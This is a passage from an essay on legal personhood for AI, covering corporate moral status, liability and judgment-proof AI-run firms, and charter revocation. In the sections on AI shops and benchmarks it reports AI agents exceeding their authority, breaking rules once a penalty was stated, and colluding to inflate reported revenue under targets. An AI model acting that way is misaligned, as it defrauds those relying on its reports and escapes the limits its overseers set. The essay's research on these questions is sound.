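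Silver tries to make the result less alarming by suggesting that companies are so different from humans that they may not deserve many human rights. But his argument is conditional, so a reader who is sure that nobody can wrong McDonald's for its own sake can instead conclude either that companies are not really agents or that agency is not enough for moral status.

### Whether an organisation could be conscious

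*If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, poses a serious challenge to Lovett and Riedener's assumption. It addresses people who think that consciousness depends entirely on how physical parts are organised. Such people usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and they would presumably say the same of an intelligent alien with a strange anatomy. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens whose heads contain millions of insects instead of neurons. If these creatures talk, plan and look after themselves, it seems prejudiced to deny them experience because of what they are made of.

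The parts of the United States also exchange enormous amounts of information. The country keeps track of its own condition, responds to threats and negotiates with other countries. Schwitzgebel argues that a materialist will struggle to name a feature that rabbits and the aliens have and the United States lacks. Some readers will take this as a reason to doubt materialism, and his argument allows for that response.

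List tentatively argues the other side in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018). He relies on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much a system's parts do as a whole beyond what they do separately. The neurons in one director's brain affect one another constantly and in great detail, whereas three directors exchange only some talk and a few votes. The theory also holds that when one system contains another, only the more integrated one is conscious, so the director would be conscious and the board would not.

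Scientists disagree sharply about this theory, which also implies that software on ordinary computers has almost no consciousness, however intelligently it behaves. List's argument therefore gives defenders of AI sentience little help in distinguishing AI from companies. People who think agency is enough for moral status cannot use the argument either, because they hold that moral status does not require consciousness.

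### The company dilemma

If agency without sentience is enough for moral status, large companies seem to have moral status. Defenders of this view must either accept that or concede that agency is not enough and name something further that an AI could have and a company lacks.

Requiring Rawls's two powers instead of simple agency does less to exclude companies than one might expect. Suppose Harbor Bakery adopts a rule of always paying its mills on time, even when it could safely pay late. It dismisses a manager who breaks the rule, and it keeps the rule after both sisters have sold their shares. That looks like a stable commitment to fair terms. Several philosophers have made arguments about companies similar to those Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make about AI. Rozeboom argues in *Corporate Moral Credit* that a company can act from goodwill without feeling anything. In *A Second-Personal Account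 of Corporate Moral Agency*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm's central test is whether a company can recognise its authority relations with other moral agents, as when it accepts that a mill is entitled to demand payment.

The fairness argument also applies to the bakery. Each year the sisters take all of its profit, although the company kept every rule and had its own plans for the money. Hardly anyone thinks the sisters wrong the company. So the argument needs a further premise to show that people would wrong an unpaid AI.

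One could accept, as Silver does, that companies have some modest moral status. This is awkward for a Rawlsian, because Rawls treats everyone with the two powers as an equal member of society. *Corporations and Voting*, a reply to Silver by the business ethicist John Hasnas, defends a similar inference from the Rawlsian principle that those subject to the law have a right to vote. Hasnas argues that if companies are moral agents, they have that right too. Most people would give up the premise before they would let companies vote.

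The other response is to find a difference between companies and AI systems. Unity is the most obvious candidate, but AI systems are hardly more unified than companies. A company's judgments are spread across many people and can conflict, so it needs procedures to stop it from contradicting itself. The three directors' votes, for example, committed the bakery to a second shop that two of them would have rejected. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call present language models "deeply inconstant", and they admit that it would be hard to say how many persons a self-copying AI would be. The bakery has one board and one entry in the register, and could keep the same promise for a century.

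*Reflection on one's own ends* looks more promising, because most companies seem to take their purpose from their owners. But some organisations change their purpose for good reasons. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded in 1938 to fight polio, and turned to birth defects after a vaccine succeeded in the 1950s. The philosopher Kendy Hess argues in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) that companies can give themselves moral principles, as Kant required of moral agents, without being conscious. If owners' control over a company's purpose disqualifies the company, developers' control over an AI's training might also disqualify the AI.

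Someone will object that in the charity's case, *people* did the reflecting. This suggests that the best candidate is *independence from members' minds*. Whenever an ordinary company keeps a promise because it is fair to do so, somebody in the company has understood the promise and seen why it matters. The company's sense of justice in a way comes from people who already have moral status. Lovett and Riedener can explain our apparent duties to the company through those people's interests, which seems to leave no duty unexplained. An AI with the two powers would have no members whose interests could explain our apparent duties to it.

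Independence is a matter of degree, though, as the directors' votes show, and it fits badly with the rest of the case for artificial persons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that the mechanism behind a commitment does not matter so long as the commitment holds. If training can replace feeling as that mechanism, it is unclear why a board of directors could not. There is also a problem in a variant of their shrimp example, in which a company hands over its work to software one job at a time, like Dan-Cohen's Personless Corporation. It would be strange if the company became a moral person when its last employee left, even though its behavior had not changed.

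A defender can answer that the company would not become a moral person, but that the software might have become one earlier, once it could exercise both powers without relying on anyone else's judgment. This is probably the most plausible way out of the dilemma, but it needs a principle that an agent made up of persons is not a further person, and *Artificial Persons* does not argue for one. With that principle, the corporate precedent would not extend to the software itself. Quern LLC could be a mere legal instrument that is not wronged by being dissolved, while the software it owned had moral claims of its own.

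## Whether liability can work on an AI that cannot suffer

If the software that runs Quern LLC feels nothing and has no moral claims of its own, punishing it does not wrong it. But it is also hard to see what punishment would achieve, because the software would feel no shame and give up no pleasures if a court fined Quern. Critics of AI personhood therefore doubt that an AI's legal duties would be worth much.

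People have long had the same doubt about companies. Edward Thurlow, Lord Chancellor of England in the late eighteenth century, reportedly said that a company could not be expected to have a conscience because it has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) examines why penalties on companies so often fail.

### How a penalty reaches a company

A fine takes money from a company, which lowers its owners' returns and gives them a reason to control or replace the managers. Managers can lose their jobs over the fines they cause, and they can go to prison for crimes they commit in the company's business. A penalty can therefore influence the people who own and run a company, even though the company itself cannot suffer.

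Coffee thought this often works badly. A heavy fine falls largely on people who did nothing wrong, such as shareholders who knew nothing about the offence. The company's wealth also limits how large a fine can usefully be. Suppose a company could gain $1 million from a crime, and the authorities have a 25 per cent chance of catching it. A fine of $4 million would make the expected penalty equal to the gain. If the chance is only 8 per cent, the fine has to be $12.5 million, which a company worth $10 million cannot pay. Coffee called this limit the "deterrence trap". A court also cannot threaten a company with prison, as it can a person who has run out of money.

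Managers may also break the law when doing so is bad for the company. Coffee imagined a manager who will miss his profit target if he obeys the law, which gives him a 50 per cent chance of losing his job. If he breaks the law, the authorities have a 40 per cent chance of catching the company. The company would probably consider that risk too high, but its conviction would hurt the manager less than losing his job would. Coffee therefore wanted prosecutors to pursue both companies and individuals.

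Suppose software replaces the managers. It cannot go to prison, and it has no career or reputation among its neighbours. If the company has an owner, as Quern does, a fine still lowers her return, and she can retrain or replace the software. The memberless flour trader has no owner, so a fine can change its conduct only if its software takes the risk of losing money into account.

Software might avoid some of the problems Coffee described, though. It has no promotion to win and no job to protect, unless its goals happen to give it a reason to keep running. The economists Coffee criticised treated the company as an amoral "black box" that responds to expected costs and benefits. He objected that real companies contain people with their own aims. A company run by one well-designed program might fit the economists' model better than any company did in 1981.

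### Compensation, deterrence and blame

Whether liability can work on an AI that cannot suffer depends on what liability is for. Its least demanding aim is compensation. The customer with the broken tooth needs money for a dentist, and that money can come from a trader that feels nothing. The trader only needs property or insurance that a court can reach.

Deterrence requires an agent whose conduct responds to expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The agent has to represent the loss as possible, have goals that the loss would set back, and act differently as a result, but it doesn't have to feel fear. List's conditions for agency are not enough, since a thermostat meets them and no fine would change what it does.

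Blame may require a capacity to suffer, because many people think that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer, whether or not this does anyone any good. Neither an AI without feelings nor a company can suffer. The American law professor Albert Alschuler wrote in 2009 that blaming a corporation makes no more sense than blaming a dagger or a fountain pen (quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Another scholar quoted there describes corporate criminal law as working by deterrence. Other lawyers defend condemning companies for its own sake, because it publicly marks what they did as wrong.

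Blame can also be an appeal to someone's moral reasons, which requires that they can understand those reasons and answer for the act. An AI with Rawls's two moral powers could perhaps do this without feeling anything, but the flour agent could not. That is a good reason not to prosecute the flour agent, but it doesn't excuse the agent's company from paying the dentist.

### A company with too little to lose

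Even an agent that responds perfectly to expected loss may do too much harm if it owns too little. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed parties whose property is worth less than the damages a court could award. Such a party pays nothing extra for harm beyond the value of its property.

Suppose the memberless flour trader can earn $60,000 this year by selling a cheap rye flour. There is a 2 per cent chance that the flour contains ergot, a poisonous fungus, and does $5 million of harm to the people who eat it. The expected harm is 2 per cent of $5 million, or $100,000. A trader that had to pay for all of the harm would expect to lose $40,000 and would not sell the flour.

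But if the trader owns only $200,000, a court can take no more than that. The trader expects to pay 2 per cent of $200,000, or $4,000, so it goes ahead with an expected gain of $56,000. Liability deters it only if its assets and insurance together exceed $3 million, because 2 per cent of $3 million is the $60,000 it stands to gain.

Shavell separates the decision to do something risky from the decision about how carefully to do it. Suppose lab tests costing $30,000 a year would cut the chance of poisoning from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected harm would fall to $25,000, and selling the flour would become worthwhile, with $5,000 to spare. The table gives the trader's expected profit under strict liability, which makes the trader pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was.

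| What the trader owns | Expected profit without tests | Expected profit with tests | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $56,000 | $29,000 | Sells untested flour |
| $1 million | $40,000 | $25,000 | Sells untested flour |
| $2.5 million | $10,000 | $17,500 | Tests the flour and sells it |
| $5 million | A loss of $40,000 | $5,000 | Tests the flour and sells it |

The trader tests only if it owns more than $2 million. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if it was careless. Testing would therefore free it from liability, and owning $1.5 million would be enough to make it test. Shavell showed that, in general, a negligence rule reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

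The trader could also lose future earnings. If a large judgment would close a business that was going to earn $1 million in later years, the trader has $1.2 million at stake. But 2 per cent of that is $24,000, which is still less than the $60,000.

An AI's lack of fear makes the problem slightly worse. In Shavell's model, people who dislike risk buy insurance voluntarily if they own enough, but a party that cares only about its average result never buys it when the possible harm exceeds its property. Without tests, full cover would cost the trader with $200,000 at least $100,000 and save it an expected payment of $4,000, so software that maximised expected profit would not buy the policy.

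### Capital, insurance and owners

One remedy is to make each company keep a minimum amount of assets, which Delaware does not require of ordinary corporations. With $5 million in reserve, the flour trader would test its flour, and its victims could recover their full losses. But the rule would shut out a trader with $1 million that was willing to pay for the tests and for the $25,000 of expected harm. Shavell makes this objection to minimum asset requirements in general.

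AI-run companies add a difficulty because their main asset may be software, which would probably sell for little after causing the poisoning of several hundred people. A regulator would have to count only property that keeps its value after a disaster, such as cash in an account that the software cannot empty.

Compulsory insurance replaces a small chance of an enormous bill with a regular premium. If the insurer can check that the trader tests its flour, a fair premium for $5 million of cover is $25,000. The premium and the tests together cost $55,000, so the trader earns $5,000 and keeps testing, as a sensible regulator would want. If the insurer cannot check, the trader has no reason to keep testing once it is insured. The insurer will expect this and charge $100,000, and the trader will give up a worthwhile business. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability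 Insurance*, reached the same general result, that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they cannot.

An insurer might be able to observe a program better than it can observe a baker. It could read the program's records, or run the same version through thousands of simulated purchases to see how often it skips the tests. But an update could change the program's behaviour overnight. And if ten thousand companies used the same model, a single fault might lead to ten thousand claims in a week, which could bankrupt the insurer.

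Lawmakers could also make owners pay what the company cannot. According to Shavell, this reduces risk to the extent that the owners have their own property at stake and can control what the company does. Quern's owner meets both conditions if she is rich enough. A member who takes a dollar a year and has no say in the company does not meet them both, and the memberless trader has no owner to pursue. The AI model's developer may have plenty of money, but it usually influences the model's general behavior, not which flour a particular company buys.

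Owner liability also removes limited liability, which is much of the reason people form companies. A legislature could restrict owner liability to harms to people such as the poisoned customers, who, unlike a bank, had no chance to ask for a personal guarantee. Shavell suggested combining remedies because each is imperfect. For Quern, insurance with the owner liable for whatever it doesn't cover seems reasonable. For a company without an owner, insurance is very hard to replace, because a minimum reserve large enough to cover a rare disaster would keep out almost every small business.

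### How AI agents have run real shops

These calculations assume that the software weighs costs sensibly. Project Vend is the best-known test of whether an AI can do this in a real business. The AI company Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs put a version of Anthropic's Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work.

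In the first phase of the trial, in 2025, the agent's instructions said that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to Willison's blog post *Project Vend*. It lost money anyway. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it turned down an offer of $100 for a product worth $15. Yet The Decoder reported that it consistently refused requests for illegal or sensitive products. The prospect of bankruptcy seems to have influenced this agent less than the limits it already followed.

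Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including stock records that always showed what the agent had paid for each item. The researchers also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set targets such as making no sales at a loss. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

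The business did begin to make money, perhaps despite its chief executive. According to Anthropic, pressure from the chief executive helped much less than a simple procedure that made the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

The agents also missed laws that applied to them. An engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to agree. Cash cancelled the plan once another member of staff told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A penalty cannot deter an agent from breaking a law it has not noticed, unless the risk of penalties makes it look for laws that apply.

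Finding the right rule is itself a skill, which *BizAgentBench* (2026) tests with 50 long tasks based on the work of a global payments company. The tasks include current and outdated policies side by side, so an agent has to work out which one applies before it does anything with consequences.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna a budget of $100,000 and a leased building, and told it to make a profit. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 was left after about five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what the AI model alone had cost to run.

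Luna also lost track of the attendance policy it had written when the shop opened, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The lab also had to step in several times over employment law, according to etailment.

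A café in Stockholm that Andon Labs opened the same month had similar problems under an agent built on Google's Gemini model. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. The agent had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. A lab employee suspected it kept forgetting what it had already bought.

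These agents forgot things and, in Anthropic's view, were too eager to please. They were not judgment-proof actors who knowingly took bad risks because someone else would bear the loss. A larger fine does little about forgetfulness or eagerness to please. People responded to the losses by giving the agents better records, procedures and instructions, which is a practical argument for making whoever can alter an agent liable for what it does.

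None of the trials tested an AI that had to bear liability itself. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the San Francisco shop belongs to a company that Andon Labs owns outright, and that the lab formally employs the staff. An unpaid employee could therefore sue the lab.

### How agents respond to fines and targets

*Business Arena* (2026) put AI agents in a simulated marketplace and fined them for trading without the required approvals. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were never fined, while MiniMax M2.5, a weaker model, averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. More capable models generally complied better, but this does not show that the fines were the reason, since an agent may follow a rule simply because it is in its instructions.

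*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether AI agents followed a rule with and without a stated penalty. It told purchasing agents based on twelve models that environmental regulations required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. With that strict wording and no other incentive, most models complied every time. Stating the penalty for a violation substantially reduced compliance in every model, and pressure from the company also reduced it. In 96 per cent of the over 6,000 violations, the agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning.

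One explanation is that stating a penalty turns a prohibition into a price. Similarly, more parents at a group of Israeli day-care centres collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. If the agents were treating the penalty as a price, they were responding to expected cost, as deterrence requires. But relying on fines to control a company with little property would then be dangerous, because the agent might otherwise have obeyed the rule without calculating the expected cost of breaking it.

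Targets can also lead AI agents to cheat, as they led Coffee's manager to. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a project of the AI company Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, had six AI agents run farms, roasters and shops in a simulated coffee trade for 90 days. When the agents had a revenue target, some pairs of rivals agreed to sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could report higher revenue. They did this without the personal pressures a human manager faces, such as a boss or a mortgage. Replacing managers with software doesn't remove the pressure that leads to fraud if the software has the same targets.

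In 2026, agents from leading AI companies also exceeded their authority in several incidents outside business simulations. So a capable agent may do its task well and still disregard the limits on it. Owners may be tempted to accept this because, as the co-founder of Andon Labs told reporters, more ruthless models made more money in the company's tests.

### Chesterman's case against personhood, and a reply

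Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, thinks that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none should do so at present. He concludes that neither usefulness nor moral worth yet justifies it.

He argues that personhood would be less useful for AI than for companies, because others can trace a company's decisions to the people in it, whereas even an AI's makers may not understand what it does. If a self-driving car became a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car. Suing would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. He says AI doesn't need personhood for trade either, because the law already recognises contracts that software makes on behalf of its users. He prefers traceable code, strict duties of oversight, and financial security to cover possible harm.

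For personhood based on moral worth, Chesterman would require a machine that demonstrably experiences the world, feels obligation and can explain why it acts as it does. Sounding human would not be enough. This requirement does not affect the case for personhood based on agency alone, whose supporters instead have to answer his argument about usefulness.

He says that artificial persons would lack "assets, conscience, or mortality". Compulsory insurance would deal with the lack of assets. On conscience and mortality, supporters can reply that losing resources can deter an agent without causing it pain. Suppose the flour agent's goal is to supply a hundred bakeries for the next ten years. A fine would leave it with less of the money it needs to do this. It can therefore avoid the fine for the same reason that it avoids an expensive mill. The company in the economists' model is also deterred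 without feeling pain.

This reply is right about what deterrence requires, but it holds only for agents whose plans depend on resources they could lose. An agent whose plans end with its current task has no use for money afterward. An agent that can move its software to a new company can leave the fine with the old one. An agent that forgets policies it set itself, such as one on attendance, may also forget the fine.

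Chesterman's alternatives also make it less clear what personhood would add, since legislatures could instead make an AI's user or manufacturer liable without fault. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, notes that such rules often assume a clear chain of causes and an identifiable defendant. Quern's victims already have a defendant, so making the agent a legal person would do little for them. The case for personhood is stronger for an AI that keeps running after its owner is gone, like the one Leibo and colleagues describe.

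With insurance, such an AI could compensate its victims even if penalties didn't influence it. If a legislature also wanted penalties to deter it, it could require an independent assessor to test each system before registration. The assessor would offer the agent the same profitable but risky deal many times in simulation, changing only the size and probability of the penalty, and check whether the agent became more careful as the expected loss rose. The purchasing agents that complied less when told about a penalty suggest that some current models would fail this test.

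## Whether legal personhood, once granted, can be taken away

If an AI-run company keeps poisoning its customers and fines do not change what its software does, the state can try to dissolve the company. Supporters of agency-only personhood consider this a safeguard because a legislature that lets an AI agent own property and make contracts could later withdraw that status, as it can with a corporation. The strength of the safeguard depends on whether states actually dissolve corporations, and on what would keep running after an AI lost its legal status.

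### How a state revokes a charter

A company's owners can end it themselves, as the two sisters did with their bakery, but revocation happens against the owners' will. In Delaware, according to Justia's *§ 284. Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (2023), the state's Attorney General files a complaint in the Court of Chancery, which can revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of the company's powers. The customer with the broken tooth cannot bring this case. An earlier version of the law, in Justia's *§ 284. Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (2016), also had the Attorney General act "upon the relation of a proper party", roughly at an outsider's request, but the legislature has since dropped those words.

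The state does not keep a company's property when a court revokes its charter. The current text of FindLaw's *§ 284. Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* allows the court to appoint trustees or receivers to wind up the business, and to make whatever orders are fair to the stockholders and creditors. As in a voluntary dissolution, creditors are normally paid before owners. The court then sends its decree to the Secretary of State, who notes it on the company's charter and in the index of companies, according to Justia's *§ 285. Dissolution or forfeiture of charter by decree of court; filing* (2023).

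The best-known American example is a New York case from 1890. In the late 1880s the owners of many of the country's sugar refineries handed their shares to a single board, which ran the refineries as one business and could keep prices up. The state sued to dissolve one of the companies, the North River Sugar Refining Company. The trial judge, Barrett, had to decide whether the company itself had committed the acts the state complained of and, if so, whether they were grounds for forfeiting its charter (*People v. North River Sugar Refining Co*). The company argued that its shareholders had made the deal and that it had done nothing itself.

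In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co*, New York's highest court rejected that defence and upheld the dissolution. The company had broken the terms on which the state created it by giving up control of its affairs to an outside board, so the court did not need to decide whether the sugar combination was an illegal monopoly. But Finch, who wrote the opinion, also set a high standard for dissolution. He called the judgment "one of corporate death" and wrote that it needed grave cause and material misconduct.

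The misconduct does not have to be malicious. In *People v. Buffalo Stone Cement Co* (1892), a New York court relied on an older decision about a turnpike company that had not built its road as its charter required. Neglecting the duty was enough, without proof of a corrupt motive. This standard suits an AI because a prosecutor could show that a flour trader kept selling untested rye without having to show whether its software had any motive.

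New York had ended the company's legal personhood, but within about a year the sugar refiners had reorganised as the American Sugar Refining Company in New Jersey, where the laws were more favourable. The same people kept running the refineries, and the new company soon controlled nearly all the sugar refining in the country.

### How seldom large companies lose their charters

States end thousands of companies every year, but mostly over paperwork. A Delaware corporation that does not pay its franchise tax for a year loses its charter automatically, and can usually get it back by paying. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) describes revocation for wrongdoing as a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes. Its example is Backpage.com, a website that repeatedly carried advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation. Delaware revoked the company's franchise in November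 2018. By then federal agents had seized the site and the company had pleaded guilty to crimes, so little of the business was left.

The National Rifle Association (NRA) fought New York's attempt to dissolve it and survived. The NRA, a gun-rights organisation with millions of members, has been a New York non-profit since 1871. In 2020 the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, sued to dissolve it, alleging that its executives had spent its money on luxuries for themselves. The NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas and announced that it would re-incorporate there. A federal bankruptcy judge dismissed the filing in 2021, finding that its purpose was to gain an advantage over the New York authorities. In March 2022 the judge in New York dismissed the claims for dissolution, reasoning that the alleged wrongs had mainly hurt the NRA and its own members and donors, not the public, and that less drastic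 remedies were available. The rest of the lawsuit continued, and in 2024 a jury ordered the organisation's former leader to repay more than $4 million.

That outcome is sensible, since dissolution would have punished the members for what the executives took from them. Revocation is so rare because a large organisation nearly always has innocent people in it, and a court can usually find a remedy that hurts them less. A memberless company run by software would have no such people inside it, though customers and suppliers might still depend on it. Judges might therefore be more willing to dissolve it.

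Prosecutors have long worried that even a criminal conviction can destroy a company, because of what happened to Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. A year later, *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) described it as "all but gone". The US Department of Justice afterwards often preferred deferred prosecution agreements, in which a company pays and promises to reform, and prosecutors eventually drop the charge.

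Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, examined the effects of convictions on companies. He searched a database of convicted organisations for publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. He counted 51 in an early draft, which is summarised in Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*.

| What happened to the company | Number |
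|---|---|
| Still in business, on the same stock exchange, with no merger or change of name | 36 |
| Merged or sold on good terms | 11 |
| Failed, for reasons other than the conviction | 4 |
| Failed because of the conviction | 0 |

This is strong evidence that conviction is not usually fatal, but prosecutors chose which companies to convict. If they offered agreements to the most fragile companies instead, the convicted ones would have been more likely to survive than companies in general. Markoff accepts that conviction would put some companies at risk by threatening their core business, and he would keep the agreements for them.

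Andersen was in that position. Its conviction meant that it could no longer audit public companies, which for an accounting firm "amounted to death", according to *Indicting Corporations Revisited*. Its clients and staff left, although no court had revoked its charter. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen's case may be a more useful precedent than the sugar case for anyone designing a way to stop an AI-run company. The sugar refiners got round the loss of a charter by filing new papers in New Jersey, but a new name would not have given Andersen back its right to audit.

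### A charter as a contract

Revocation punishes one company for what it did. In the early United States, it was harder for a legislature to take a power away from every company, including those that had behaved well.

The leading case is *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). The British Crown had chartered the college in 1769 under a board of trustees who chose their own successors. In 1816 New Hampshire passed laws that renamed it Dartmouth University, enlarged the board and put it under overseers, most of whom the state would select. The old trustees sued, and the US Supreme Court sided with them. It held that the charter was a contract, and the Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the obligation of contracts".

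Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as an artificial being that exists "only in contemplation of law", and he did not think the college had interests of its own. The contract protected the people who had given money on the understanding that the trustees would spend it as the charter provided. Most of those donors were dead by 1819, but Marshall reasoned that the college stood in their place and carried out their wishes as they would have done if they had been immortal.

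That reasoning could easily cover an AI. In Kurki's example, a property tycoon puts an AI permanently in charge of a company. After his death, a lawyer could argue that the charter records a bargain between him and the state, and that a legislature would break it by taking away the AI's powers. This argument would rest on the founder's claim, so the AI would not need one of its own.

States can avoid this problem by reserving the power to change a charter when they grant it, as Justice Joseph Story noted in the Dartmouth case. Any later change is then part of the bargain. States soon wrote such reservations into their statutes and constitutions, and Delaware law now makes every charter subject to any amendments the legislature later passes.

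Courts never needed a reserved power to punish misconduct. In an earlier case, which a New York court quoted in *Lorillard v. Clyde* (1891), Story had written that a company could lose its franchises by misusing them, as a "tacit condition" of every grant. But the government had to prove the misuse in court. Under the reserved power, the legislature can act without alleging misconduct.

A reserved power to repeal a charter still has limits. In 1872 Massachusetts repealed the charter of a small freight railway in Boston and gave its route to a competitor. The Supreme Court upheld the repeal in *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* (1882) because the state had reserved the power, but it added that the company's existing property and contract rights survived for the benefit of its shareholders and creditors. A legislature that registers AI companies under a reserved power could similarly stop them from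 making new contracts, but it could not simply keep their money or cancel what others owed them.

A legislature can reserve the power to revoke AI personhood by adding one sentence to the law. The Dartmouth decision is a reason to add it before the first AI is registered, but not a reason to refuse AI personhood. Using the power later is harder, because companies can leave. When New Jersey tightened its corporate laws in 1913, many of its companies moved to Delaware.

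### Constitutional rights, and whose they are

A reserved power does not let a state override the rest of the Constitution. From the late nineteenth century, the Supreme Court gave companies constitutional rights that a state could not remove by amending a charter. Whether an AI company would also have these rights depends on why the Court granted them.

Several of these rights protect the people behind a company, most plainly in *Hobby Lobby*. A flour trader with no members has no owners whose religious liberty a court could protect. *Hobby Lobby* also interpreted an ordinary statute, so Congress could reverse it by a simple majority in each house.

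Free speech is harder to classify. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a Massachusetts law that forbade companies to spend money on most referendums. The majority said the right question was whether the law restricted speech that the Constitution protects, rather than whether companies have free-speech rights of their own. It reasoned that political argument is useful to voters whoever pays for it. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Court extended this reasoning to elections for office, again by five to four. Companies and unions could spend as much as they liked on political messages, as long as they did not coordinate with a candidate.

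*Citizens United* gives two kinds of reason for protecting corporate speech. The majority called companies "associations of citizens" and said that citizens do not lose their rights by organising. It also said that listeners should be free to hear an argument and judge it for themselves.

Suppose the memberless flour trader buys advertisements against a ballot measure that would require ergot tests, and the state bans the advertisements. The ban deprives voters of an argument that some of them might have found persuasive, even though no members lose a chance to speak through the trader. A court that followed *Bellotti* closely could strike down the ban for that reason, without deciding whether software can have opinions.

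A court could also decline to go that far. In 2012 the Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion a ruling that Congress may bar most foreign citizens from spending money on American elections, although their advertisements are as informative as anyone else's. The speaker's identity evidently matters, at least when the speaker is outside the political community. An AI company with no members seems closer to the foreign citizen than to an association of voters. In his dissent in *Citizens United*, Justice John Paul Stevens objected that companies have no beliefs, feelings or desires. The majority answered, in effect, that the people in them do, but a court could not give that answer for software running alone.

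Rulings that protect corporations for the sake of the people behind them would therefore mostly not protect an AI company with no human members, though the free-speech rulings might. A company with even one human member would be in a stronger position, because a lawyer could present every restriction on the company as a restriction on that person. This gives an AI's backers a reason to recruit a member for a dollar a year, even in states that don't require a company to have one.

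The law professor James Boyle treats the history of corporate personhood as both a model and a warning in *The Line* (2024), his book on AI and personhood. He thinks the law might come to recognise AI either out of empathy, because people see something of themselves in it, or for convenience, as it recognised companies. The corporate example shows that recognition for convenience can lead further than it first appears to. The United States adopted the Fourteenth Amendment after the Civil War to protect people who had been enslaved, and within two decades companies were relying on it in court. Judges extended the status case by case, without any legislature deciding that this should happen.

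The history of corporate personhood does not prove that courts would expand the rights of AI companies in the same way. Judges now know that history, and some would resist repeating it. But a legislature cannot guarantee that AI personhood will remain limited to owning, contracting and suing, because it does not control what future judges will decide.

### Montana and Hawaii try to take a power back

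Two American states are now testing whether a corporate liberty that has become entrenched in this way can be weakened. They are redefining what a company has the power to do.

Montana banned companies from spending on elections in 1912, after copper-mining magnates had dominated its politics for decades. The Supreme Court struck down that law in 2012, relying on *Citizens United* (Thomas, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*, 2026). Jeff Mangan, who used to oversee the state's campaign rules, then looked for a way around the ruling. His proposal relies on the states' old authority to decide which powers a company gets (Mother Jones, *Is Montana holding the key to undoing Citizens United?*, 2026). For more than a century, states competing for business have let companies do anything lawful. Mangan's plan removes their power to spend money on elections.

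The first draft, from August 2025, would have amended the state constitution to withdraw every power of every "artificial person" in Montana and then grant back only those needed for lawful business or charity (wording quoted in KTVH's *Supporters submit proposed ballot measure to cut off corporate political spending*). In January 2026 the Montana Supreme Court unanimously kept it off the ballot. The court reasoned that the state constitution requires a separate vote on each change, and that a voter might want to stop companies from spending on politics without changing their other powers (Ehrlick, *SupCo halts ballot initiative seeking corporate ban on election spending*).

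Within days, Mangan's group refiled the proposal as a narrower constitutional amendment and as an ordinary statute, which would need fewer signatures. The court later cleared the amendment too, but only the statute reached the ballot, as Initiative 194. About 65 per cent of voters approved it on November 3, 2026. The law covers companies, unions and most non-profits, including those from other states, and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. UA.News' *Montana approves limits on corporate election spending*, relaying a CNBC report, says that violators could lose state-granted privileges such as limited liability until they give up the money they spent unlawfully.

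Opponents sued at once in *Frontier Institute v. Knudsen*, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment and is too vague. The plaintiffs include several non-profit groups and the state Republican Party, which is not a corporation but benefits from corporate spending (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*). One plaintiff worries that its ordinary work, such as scoring legislators' votes, could now bring penalties that would close it down (Thomas, 2026, *Lawsuit Challenges Montana Anti-Dark Money Initiative Days After Voters Approve It*).

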